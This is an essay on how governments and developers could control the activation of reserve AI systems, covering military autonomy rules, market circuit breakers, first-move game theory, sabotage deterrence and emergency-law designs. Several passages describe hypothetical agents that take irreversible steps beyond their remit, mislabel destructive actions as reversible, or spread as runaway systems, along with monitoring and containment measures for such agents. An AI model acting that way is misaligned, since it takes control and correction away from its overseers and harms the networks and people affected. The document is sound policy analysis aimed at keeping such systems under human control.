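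Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks while an operator supervises them. The systems under the greatest time pressure can therefore be exempt from these reviews. That is reasonable for a ship shooting at incoming missiles, since it fires into a small area for a short time, but much less reasonable for software that can spread.

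Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the 2019 paper and then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Approval to field a weapon does not settle when to use it. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, writes that commanders who authorise or direct its use must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

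The 2023 directive also leaves a large gap for the systems at issue here, because it does not apply to autonomous capabilities for cyberspace. An agent that hunts a rival's agent through computer networks would fall outside it, even though a drone with much less autonomy would need two reviews.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of the rules within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The new version was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) examined the competing definitions of autonomy in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. But a system could pass under one year's rules and still be in reserve several versions later, so holders should check stored systems against each new version.

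*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the update should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. On that view, a program that assigns targets to a thousand drones is itself a weapon. This follows the directive's definition, which depends on what the human does rather than what the weapon is made of. But unless the update also drops the exclusion for cyberspace, it would still be unclear whether the directive covers an agent that only deletes files or shuts down servers.

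CSIS also wants the military to experiment sooner, because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, are more worried about what tests miss. Rules for older weapons were based on fixed and predictable behaviour, but a learned system can fail in surroundings that differ only slightly from its tests. These positions are compatible if the experiments are held on closed ranges, though a range cannot reproduce an opponent's best efforts to defeat the system.

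Meanwhile, the institutions are growing quickly. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) describes the schedule for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Whoever runs it will need to know which of its systems may respond on their own.

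### What a forced pause does

An automatic system can be tested against known threats, but it is harder to predict how several will react to one another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's system also fires back, fighting could start before either commander knows about the first shot.

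Financial markets provide the best-documented case. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to the joint report by two US market regulators, high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts, then quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

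The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes before an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause and the price began to recover, but the disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a cent and others at $100,000. A British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market, including on that day. Researchers disagree about how much this contributed, but the regulators' account of the feedback between the programs does not depend on one person having caused the crash.

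The pause worked because it interrupted the feedback, even though nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds. The rules adopted afterwards also give people time to react. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Under rules in force since 2013, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, stops again if it falls 13%, and ends for the day if it falls 20%.

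Pauses can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold shares in multiple companies, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade some of the shares it held. An emergency stop for AI agents could have similar effects if it froze one half of a repair and left the other half running.

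Two differences limit the comparison. An exchange can stop all its participants at once, but nobody can make two hostile agents on the internet stop together, and a defender that pauses alone may give the attacker time to act unopposed. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades of May 2010 afterwards, but no authority can undo a power cut that has already happened.

A holder can still use pauses on its own side. It could make its agent stop after a fixed number of changes until a separate monitor confirms that the changes had the intended effect. It could also cap the agent's speed, though this would sometimes give an opponent an advantage. The cap would prevent the agent from automatically speeding up in response to faster activity around it, the way the selling program did in 2010.

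### Authorising only what can be undone

One possible compromise is to authorise reversible defensive steps in advance and require a fresh decision for everything else. A defensive AI could disconnect infected machines, cancel stolen passwords and block suspicious traffic without further approval. It would need a new order to enter someone else's computers, destroy data or copy itself to another network.

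Disconnecting a machine works well under time pressure because it takes seconds and may give people the minutes they need for the harder decision. Errors also do less harm, since a false alarm would lead to an inconvenience instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses similar tests to identify lower-risk military uses of AI, including whether the stakes are small, whether people have time to review the result and whether operators can isolate the system if it fails.

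Even a reversible step can have irreversible consequences. An engineer can reconnect a hospital's network in a minute, but that does not help a patient who needed it during the outage. Whether a step is reversible depends on the machine, the time of day and who relies on it, so the holder has to classify its own equipment in advance. At hospitals, power stations and air traffic control centres, even a simple disconnection should require a fresh decision.

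Other countries may also not see a defensive step as defensive. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the country that loses them could believe that a nuclear attack is coming. Similarly, a server that looks like part of a cyberattack may belong to a third country's ministry. Blocking its traffic at one's own border is fairly safe, but switching it off remotely is an operation on foreign territory, even if the owner can switch it back on.

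The hardest problem is that an agent chooses its own steps, and each step might be reversible while the sequence is not. An agent could move a database to a safer machine, cancel the old passwords and wipe the infected disk before engineers discover that the copy was incomplete. A list of permitted actions would have allowed the first two steps, and perhaps the third if the agent classed it as cleaning. Limiting an agent to reversible actions gives no protection if the agent decides which of its actions count as reversible.

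Shanahan warns that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that telling an agent to stay on the holder's own network is not enough. The holder should give the agent no passwords for anything outside that network, and route its traffic through equipment that blocks outside connections and that the agent cannot change. Before the agent starts work, the holder should also make backups that the agent cannot reach, because its actions are reversible only if somebody else can reverse them.

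With those controls, the line can probably hold, but only inside networks that the holder owns and understands, because the holder has no backups of other people's machines and does not know what depends on them. Advance permission should end at that boundary, even if some attacks succeed as a result.

The remaining approvers also need enough time to refuse. If an agent sent one officer 400 requests an hour, the officer would have nine seconds for each and would soon approve them as uncritically as the Patriot crews trusted their radar. A single request covering a fixed list of targets would leave the officer time to think.

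## Why each side may activate first out of fear of the other

A government deciding whether to activate a reserve system may face a rival that has one too. Each side then has to estimate how likely the other is to activate first, knowing that the other is making the same estimate. Even if both governments would prefer to leave their systems off, they could activate them because neither trusts the other to wait.

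In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied the nuclear version of this problem. He asked whether a small chance of attack could grow as each side came to fear what the other feared. Similarly, when an armed homeowner surprises an armed burglar, both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

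### One threshold, two sides

Suppose a side that activates its system loses 2 units through accidents, diplomatic damage and the risk of losing control, whether or not its rival also activates. A side that waits while the other activates loses 10. If both wait, neither loses anything.

Let p be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will move first. Waiting has an expected loss of 10p and activating has a loss of 2, so activating is the better choice when

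10p > 2, or p > 0.2

This is the same kind of threshold as the one for acting on an alarm, except that the threat comes from the other side, which is making the same calculation.

Suppose everybody knows that each side has a 10% chance of activating for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a reckless leader or a technical fault. Each side's expected loss from waiting is 1, so both wait. If B's chance rises to 25%, A's expected loss from waiting rises to 2.5, so A activates. B's leaders may not want to start anything, but they can follow A's reasoning, so they activate too. An increase of only 15 percentage points in B's chance of activating therefore makes it certain that both sides will activate.

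In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) showed that rational players who know each other's odds do not enter a gradual spiral of fear. If either of the basic risks is large enough to justify moving first, both sides move; otherwise, both can see that they have nothing more to fear. This is more reassuring than the popular view that mutual suspicion is enough to start a war.

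### How the fear can grow

The reassurance disappears if people are nervous or their warning systems make mistakes. A frightened homeowner is more likely to shoot by accident, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too. The same thing can happen between governments even if neither panics. A government that fears being caught by surprise will respond on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its rival notices the higher risk and lowers its own standard of evidence.

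Suppose each side starts with a 5% chance of activating and adds 0.8 times its estimate of the other side's chance. The estimates rise from 5% to 9%, then 12.2%, 14.8% and so on, until the eighth, 20.8%, passes the threshold and both sides activate. If each side added only 0.5 times the other's chance, the estimates would level off at 10% and both would wait. The starting risk is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

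A committee can react this way too. Schelling pointed out that if members have different thresholds and chance affects who turns up to vote, a majority vote to attack becomes more likely as the fear of being attacked rises. Requiring a vote before activation may prevent other errors, but it doesn't stop a side from activating first out of fear.

Changing the two costs can also change the outcome. The table shows what happens if each side sees a steady 10% chance that the other will move first.

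| Cost of activating first | Cost of being second | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Both wait |
| 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Both activate |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | Both wait |
| 6 | 10 | 0.60 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | Both activate |

The last row poses a problem for safety engineers. Making a system less dangerous to switch on reduces the harm from a mistaken activation, but it also makes activating first more tempting. If moving first brings a gain instead of a loss, each side should activate even if it is sure the other will wait.

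### Acting before a rival grows stronger

So far the reason to act has been pre-emption, which means acting first because the other side seems about to act. Another reason is prevention, which means acting early because you expect the other side to grow stronger. A credible assurance that nobody plans to attack this week removes the case for pre-emption but not for prevention, because it doesn't limit what the rival could do in two years.

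In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight over such shifts in power when war is costly and a bargain could leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A side that is falling behind would accept a fair bargain, but it cannot trust the side that is getting stronger to keep it later.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. A war now would decide the division for both years, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. State A has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year.

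- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to B.
- B could offer A all 100 this year and 40 next year. A would get 140 and B would get 60, so both would do better than by fighting.
- By next year, though, A could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from a war. B then has no reason to give A more than 10.

A can foresee this, so it values the offer at 110 instead of 140 and fights now. They fight because no one can make B keep its promise, even though neither side has misjudged the other or wanted a war for its own sake.

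### The timetables of 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of governments losing control of their own preparations. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany expected to fight both Russia and France, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and when Russia did not, Germany declared war on it on 1 August.

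The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the railway schedules behind these plans forced the powers into a war none of them had intended. Some good evidence supports this. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II, who briefly believed that France might stay out, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that he could not improvise the movement of a million men.

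Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). On his reading, the leaders knew that general mobilisation would probably mean war with Germany, and the Russians chose it because they already thought war was unavoidable. Leaders could also still stop a mobilisation. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, before ordering it again the next day. A German general, Hermann von Staab, later wrote a book to show that the railways could have carried out the Kaiser's order.

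Germany also had a preventive motive. According to its foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke had told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. A slower timetable would not have removed that motive.

Trachtenberg seems to be right that the timetables did not force leaders into war. They still mattered, because Russia's precautionary mobilisation gave Germany a deadline for acting. Russia could have kept a mobilised army on its own side of the border for weeks, whereas Germany's plan went straight from mobilisation to an attack through Belgium. A plan for a held-back AI system should be like Russia's, allowing the holder to prepare the system fully and then wait.

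Pre-emptive wars are also rare. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. This is encouraging, but governments in most of those years had days or weeks to find out what a rival was doing.

### How much of this applies to AI

The danger is greatest if moving first brings a lasting advantage. The Modern War Institute essay describes two possibilities. A highly advanced AI might disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its cyber defences, so being second could be disastrous. Or AI might spread like electricity, which took decades to have its effects because people had to reorganise their work around it. In that case, a country that activated its system a month after its rival would lose little.

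Whether activating first gives a lasting advantage may depend on what the system is used for. Putting a model to work on AI research could produce a lead that grows, since each improvement helps with the next. A single attack on a rival's networks is less likely to have a lasting effect unless it also prevents the rival from rebuilding. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, but leaders will act on what they believe. The essay suggests that American officials tone down their claims about AI wonder weapons, which seems wise, because a boast can make a rival think it would lose more by waiting.

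Fear of sabotage gives a holder with only one data centre a motive to use the system before losing it, as with nuclear launch on warning. Fear of theft gives the holder a reason to prevent the theft, because afterwards it could still use the system but would have lost its lead. Keeping more copies increases the fear of theft.

It is also hard to show that a system is off. A data centre uses electricity and sends traffic whether its machines are training a model, serving customers or attacking someone. An inspector could check that particular computers are idle, but could not rule out a copy of the weights running elsewhere. Schelling saw a similar difficulty with warning systems. An inspector can count radars, but cannot find out how much evidence a government will demand in a crisis, because the government has not yet decided.

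Uncertainty can also make people more cautious. In the first example, activating fully protected the side that moved first. If activating stopped only half of the rival's attacks, the expected loss would be 2 + 5p from activating and still 10p from waiting, so the threshold for activating would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. A government that doubts its own untested system has good reason to wait, as long as its leaders hear about the doubts.

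### Threatening each other's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals could spy on the project, sabotage it covertly, attack it openly through computer networks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since each state knows this, none would try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

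Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They propose ways to keep it stable, such as making clear which actions would bring which response and building data centres away from cities. A supporter could add that the threat need not be certain to succeed, since a company planning to spend billions on a project might hesitate at even a modest chance of losing everything.

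The proposal addresses the commitment problem because a state that is falling behind doesn't need to trust promises if it can stop the leader later. But this depends on sabotage remaining effective, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

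*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticises the nuclear comparison, partly because governments are unlikely to know how close a rival is to the threshold. The comparison also fails because MAIM requires an AI project to stay vulnerable, which gives its owner a motive to hide it and finish quickly. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, became more stable when each side's weapons could survive an attack, because neither side had to hurry.

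In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), Mueller and four colleagues expected that the United States would seldom find it worthwhile to strike first, partly because such attacks need unusually good intelligence. Even a successful attack can backfire. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing pushed Iraq into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

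Sabotage is most useful against a system that is still in training, because damage to the computers can delay the project. After training, a copy of the weights on an offline disk may survive an attack. MAIM therefore offers little protection against a held-back system that already exists. It may also encourage an early attack, since a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes training. A government might also activate its own held-back AI to carry out the sabotage, which is the kind of dangerous activation the policy is meant to prevent.

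### The same pressure between companies

Companies can also fear being second. A developer that uses a new model internally before testing it thoroughly risks an accident, but one that waits may lose customers, staff and its lead in research. Because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, a company can judge its own interests correctly and still activate far too readily. If activation does 2 units of harm but the company bears only 0.5, its threshold is 0.05 instead of 0.2, as in the last row of the table.

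Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that companies can also compete to be safer. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His account is plausible for practices that help with hiring, but less convincing for a long delay, because rivals gain from a company's delay whether or not they admire it.

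Companies in the same country have an advantage over governments because the state can enforce promises between them. If the law made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each would lose less by waiting, since its competitors would be waiting too.

This works only within one country. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume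 research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

A pause by the United States is a better signal than a speech because it requires giving something up, but China's government might also see it as a chance to catch up. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that Washington and Beijing both worry that restraint would give the other an advantage, and that neither is prepared to slow down.

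### Making it safer to wait

The most dependable remedy is a reserve that can survive an attack, because it reduces the loss from being second. If that loss falls from 10 to 4, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Building such a reserve sometimes requires more weapons. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile. If both sides have ten, a first strike leaves the victim with about five, but if both have 100, it leaves about 50. Schelling noted that concern about surprise attack can therefore favor more weapons where ordinary disarmament would favor fewer.

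For AI, spare copies and computers serve the same purpose. Ideally, they should be able to restore essential services and defend the holder's own networks but unable to attack anyone. Otherwise, the rival may see a larger reserve as preparation for a first move. A reserve that survives an attack also does not address a state's fear of falling behind.

A government can also help its rival feel safe. Schelling (2005, first published in 1960) argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack is compatible with a national military policy. Elsewhere he compared rivals to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, the United States might help China detect runaway AI agents, so that China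 less often blames Washington by mistake. The United States would have to withhold anything that shows how to avoid detection.

Advance notice is a simpler measure. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Governments could do the same before large cyber exercises or tests of a defensive agent. But the notice has to reach the people monitoring for attacks, and in 1995 notice of the Norwegian rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators. An attacker could also announce an exercise as cover for a real attack.

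In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces statements in which both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

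A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a hotline is useless if nobody answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

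Even an answered call helps only if the listener has reason to believe the caller. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack, and that the rival would call to explain 90% of accidents but would also call and falsely claim an accident in 30% of attacks. After a call, the chance of an attack falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5%, which is below the 20% threshold. If the rival would lie in 90% of attacks, the chance stays at 30%. The caller should therefore offer something an attacker would be reluctant to give away, such as a list of the affected machines or a working way to shut the agent down.

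The hotline also makes silence more alarming. With the original figures, if no call comes, the chance of an attack rises from 30% to 75%. But the rival may be silent because its own developer hasn't noticed anything, as happened to Anthropic in January. Officials should assume that many accidents will go unexplained at first, and should ask the rival before drawing conclusions from silence.

Settling fears about a rival's future strength would take limits on development that each side could check, not just a message about a current incident. The two governments remain far apart on rules. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

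## Declaring, limiting and ending an emergency activation

A government that activates a reserve system also has to decide when to turn it off. Constitutions have long dealt with similar decisions. About nine in ten contain emergency provisions, which usually shift power from the legislature and courts to the executive and reduce citizens' rights for a time. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020 alone, during the first wave of Covid-19.

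Any emergency law has to answer five questions:

1. Who declares the emergency?
2. Who uses the extra powers?
3. What do the powers cover?
4. When do they end?
5. Who reviews their use?

### The Roman dictatorship

In the Roman Republic, two consuls shared the highest executive office for a year at a time. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that they appoint a dictator. Ackerman (2004) points out in *The Emergency Constitution* that the consul who made the appointment was strictly barred from choosing himself. Because he would be giving power to someone else, he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real.

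A Roman dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could extend the term. He had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed past his term.

The dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla, a general, revived it in 82 BC after his army captured Rome. Both consuls were dead, and a new law made him dictator with no fixed end date and the power to rewrite the constitution. He had his opponents hunted down and killed, then gave up the office voluntarily. Julius Caesar, who also came to power through civil war, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators murdered him.

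The six-month limit on early Roman dictators held because they led citizens who went home after a campaign, and a dictator who ignored the limit could not count on his troops. By the time of Sulla and Caesar, soldiers relied on their general for money and land.

Ackerman doubts that the Roman model would work today, since it would be odd to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis begins. This is a good objection to appointing a temporary ruler, but it matters less for an AI system, because one body can declare the emergency and another can operate the system without anyone losing office.

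### Ackerman's escalator

Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman feared a cycle in which each attack led to new repressive laws that outlasted the panic. He wanted emergency powers that would reassure the public, help prevent a second attack and then expire.

Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and for two weeks at most if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every extension after that 80%. After six to eight months, 21 members of a 100-member chamber could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension.

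The rising threshold changes how politicians behave even before it blocks an extension. Legislators can support the emergency at first and vote against it later without looking weak, because they have already shown that they take the threat seriously. An executive who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint, but also a reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. After an emergency ends, the threshold for declaring a new one would come down in the same steps, to prevent a government from letting one lapse and immediately declaring another.

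The plan has a legal weakness in the United States. Ackerman admitted that it had no chance as a constitutional amendment and suggested putting much of it into an ordinary statute. But Congress can amend a statute by ordinary majorities if the president agrees, perhaps in the same panic that the statute was meant to control. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed having a separate constitution for emergencies. Ackerman meant his design for occasional attacks and doubted that any legal structure could protect liberty under constant ones. If hostile AI agents attacked every week, the escalator would probably either stop limiting activations or leave the country without a defence it needed.

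### Schmitt's objection

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, thought this whole approach was mistaken. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in 1922. He argued that laws are written for normal situations, and that nobody can list in advance every danger or everything it might take to meet one. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a situation is exceptional, without a rule that settles the question. In his view, a court or parliament that can overrule this decision is the real sovereign.

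Germany's constitution, for example, let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. The president did so in February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, and the Nazi government never restored them.

Ackerman answers that most emergencies do not threaten the existence of the state, so leaders do not need unlimited power to deal with them. This works for a terrorist attack but less well for a runaway AI, which might threaten the state. A better reply is that a law can specify who decides, how long the decision lasts and who can reverse it without defining the exception. Rome, for example, managed for three centuries without an exact definition of a crisis.

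Schmitt still has a point about enforcement. If a ruler declares that the rules no longer apply, the outcome depends on whether soldiers, police and officials keep obeying him. For most of history, an end date could constrain a ruler because enough of these people could refuse to obey him after it passed.

### How American limits have worked

Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, not the Constitution. So Congress ought to be able to limit them. It tried in 1976, after a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in effect. Little reports on History.com that one was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933.

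The National Emergencies Act ended those four and set rules for new ones. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a president must publish a proclamation and specify which legal powers the government will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues. As first written, the act also let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature.

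Congress lost that power in 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive with a resolution that the president has no chance to veto. Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives instead of 51 and 218. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but only because Joe Biden signed the resolution despite opposing it.

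Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act by February 2026, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The oldest of these dates from November 1979 and concerns Iranian government property. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, lists 15 emergencies from before 2009 that presidents were still renewing. Annual renewal has become so routine that in 2018 the government renewed another Iranian emergency two months late, after it had technically lapsed, and that emergency is still in force.

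Most of these emergencies only provide a legal basis for economic sanctions, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is. But the same declaration can make much stronger powers available. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counts more than 130 emergency powers in all, including the power to close communications facilities. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, cites the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 over a supposed shortage. The administration used it to keep coal plants open while trying to block new wind farms, which would have added to the supply.

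Reformers want emergencies to end if Congress does nothing. At present, an emergency continues if the president publishes a notice and Congress does not act. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would end an emergency after 20 days on which Congress is in session unless both houses approve it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) would also require Congress to approve each renewal. The most useful lesson for AI is that the system should be turned off unless the legislature votes to keep it on, because a busy, divided or frightened legislature will often fail to act.

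A time limit also needs a clear starting point. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. In 2011, American aircraft kept attacking targets in Libya after the 60 days had passed. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it involved no ground troops and little risk to Americans. An attack by AI agents would put no soldiers at risk, so by that reasoning the 60 days might never begin. A law on AI activation should count the time from when the system first runs, whatever the government calls the operation.

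Courts have been more willing to limit what a president does in an emergency than to question whether one exists. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The ruling left the emergencies in place, and Trump renewed the one about trade deficits a month later. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours. That law limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

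More than a year passed between the first of these tariff orders and the ruling, and the government collected over $130 billion in that time. A government can refund money, but a ruling would have come far too late if an AI system had spent that year inside other people's networks.

### Evidence from other countries

The American record is only one case. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), compares constitutions around the world by scoring six features of their emergency provisions and combining the scores into an index. It then uses statistics to sort the constitutions into six groups with similar rules. Without an index, it would be hard to find out whether any of the rules make a difference. But an index does lose detail, and some legal scholars think that such different texts cannot be meaningfully compared.

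Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity when the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had expected stronger emergency powers to help governments save lives. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

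*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Mahdi Khesali, examined whether governments obey their own emergency rules. It judged 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, unlawful. Political turmoil was more likely than a natural disaster to lead to an unlawful emergency. In a closer study of 97 emergencies, countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for declaring one were more likely to break the rules.

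These are correlations, and a country with weak institutions may both write loose rules and break them. Still, the studies do not support the idea that a government needs broad powers and an easy way to declare an emergency in order to protect people. For an AI system, they support a short list of grounds for activation and a declaration that takes some effort to obtain.

### A 14-day activation

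The five questions could have the following answers in a country whose legislature has one chamber of 100 members:

1. A standing panel of three people declares the emergency if two of them agree.
2. The national cyber defence agency operates the system. It can ask for a declaration but cannot make one, and the panel cannot give the system orders.
3. The declaration names one version of the system, one task and the networks that the system may enter.
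4. The activation ends after 14 days. The legislature can renew it for 14 days at a time, with 51 votes, then 60, then 70, then 80 for every renewal after that.
5. Equipment that the system cannot alter records everything it does. A court and a committee led by the opposition can read this log from the first day.

The 14-day limit applies to the whole emergency, but an order to enter computers that belong to somebody else should still expire within hours. Nguyen (2026) argues in *Who May Command?* that any change in a system's tools, data access, objective or degree of autonomy is a change of power and needs fresh authorisation. Without that rule, the agency could start with a modest system on 1 March and have a very different one by 14 March under the same authorisation.

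Suppose that on 1 March a hostile AI agent is spreading through hospital networks and the panel activates the defensive system. The votes might go like this:

| Date | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None (panel decides) | – | The system starts |
| 15 March | 51 | 90 | Renewed |
| 29 March | 60 | 72 | Renewed |
| 12 April | 70 | 58 | The system stops |

Under a simple majority rule, 58 votes would have kept the system running, perhaps for years, but under the escalator 42 members are enough to stop it. The agency then gets up to 48 hours to shut the system down in an orderly way, so it does not leave a hospital's repairs half finished. To activate it again, the government needs 70 votes in the first two weeks, 60 in the next two and 51 in the two after that. After those six weeks, the panel can again act alone.

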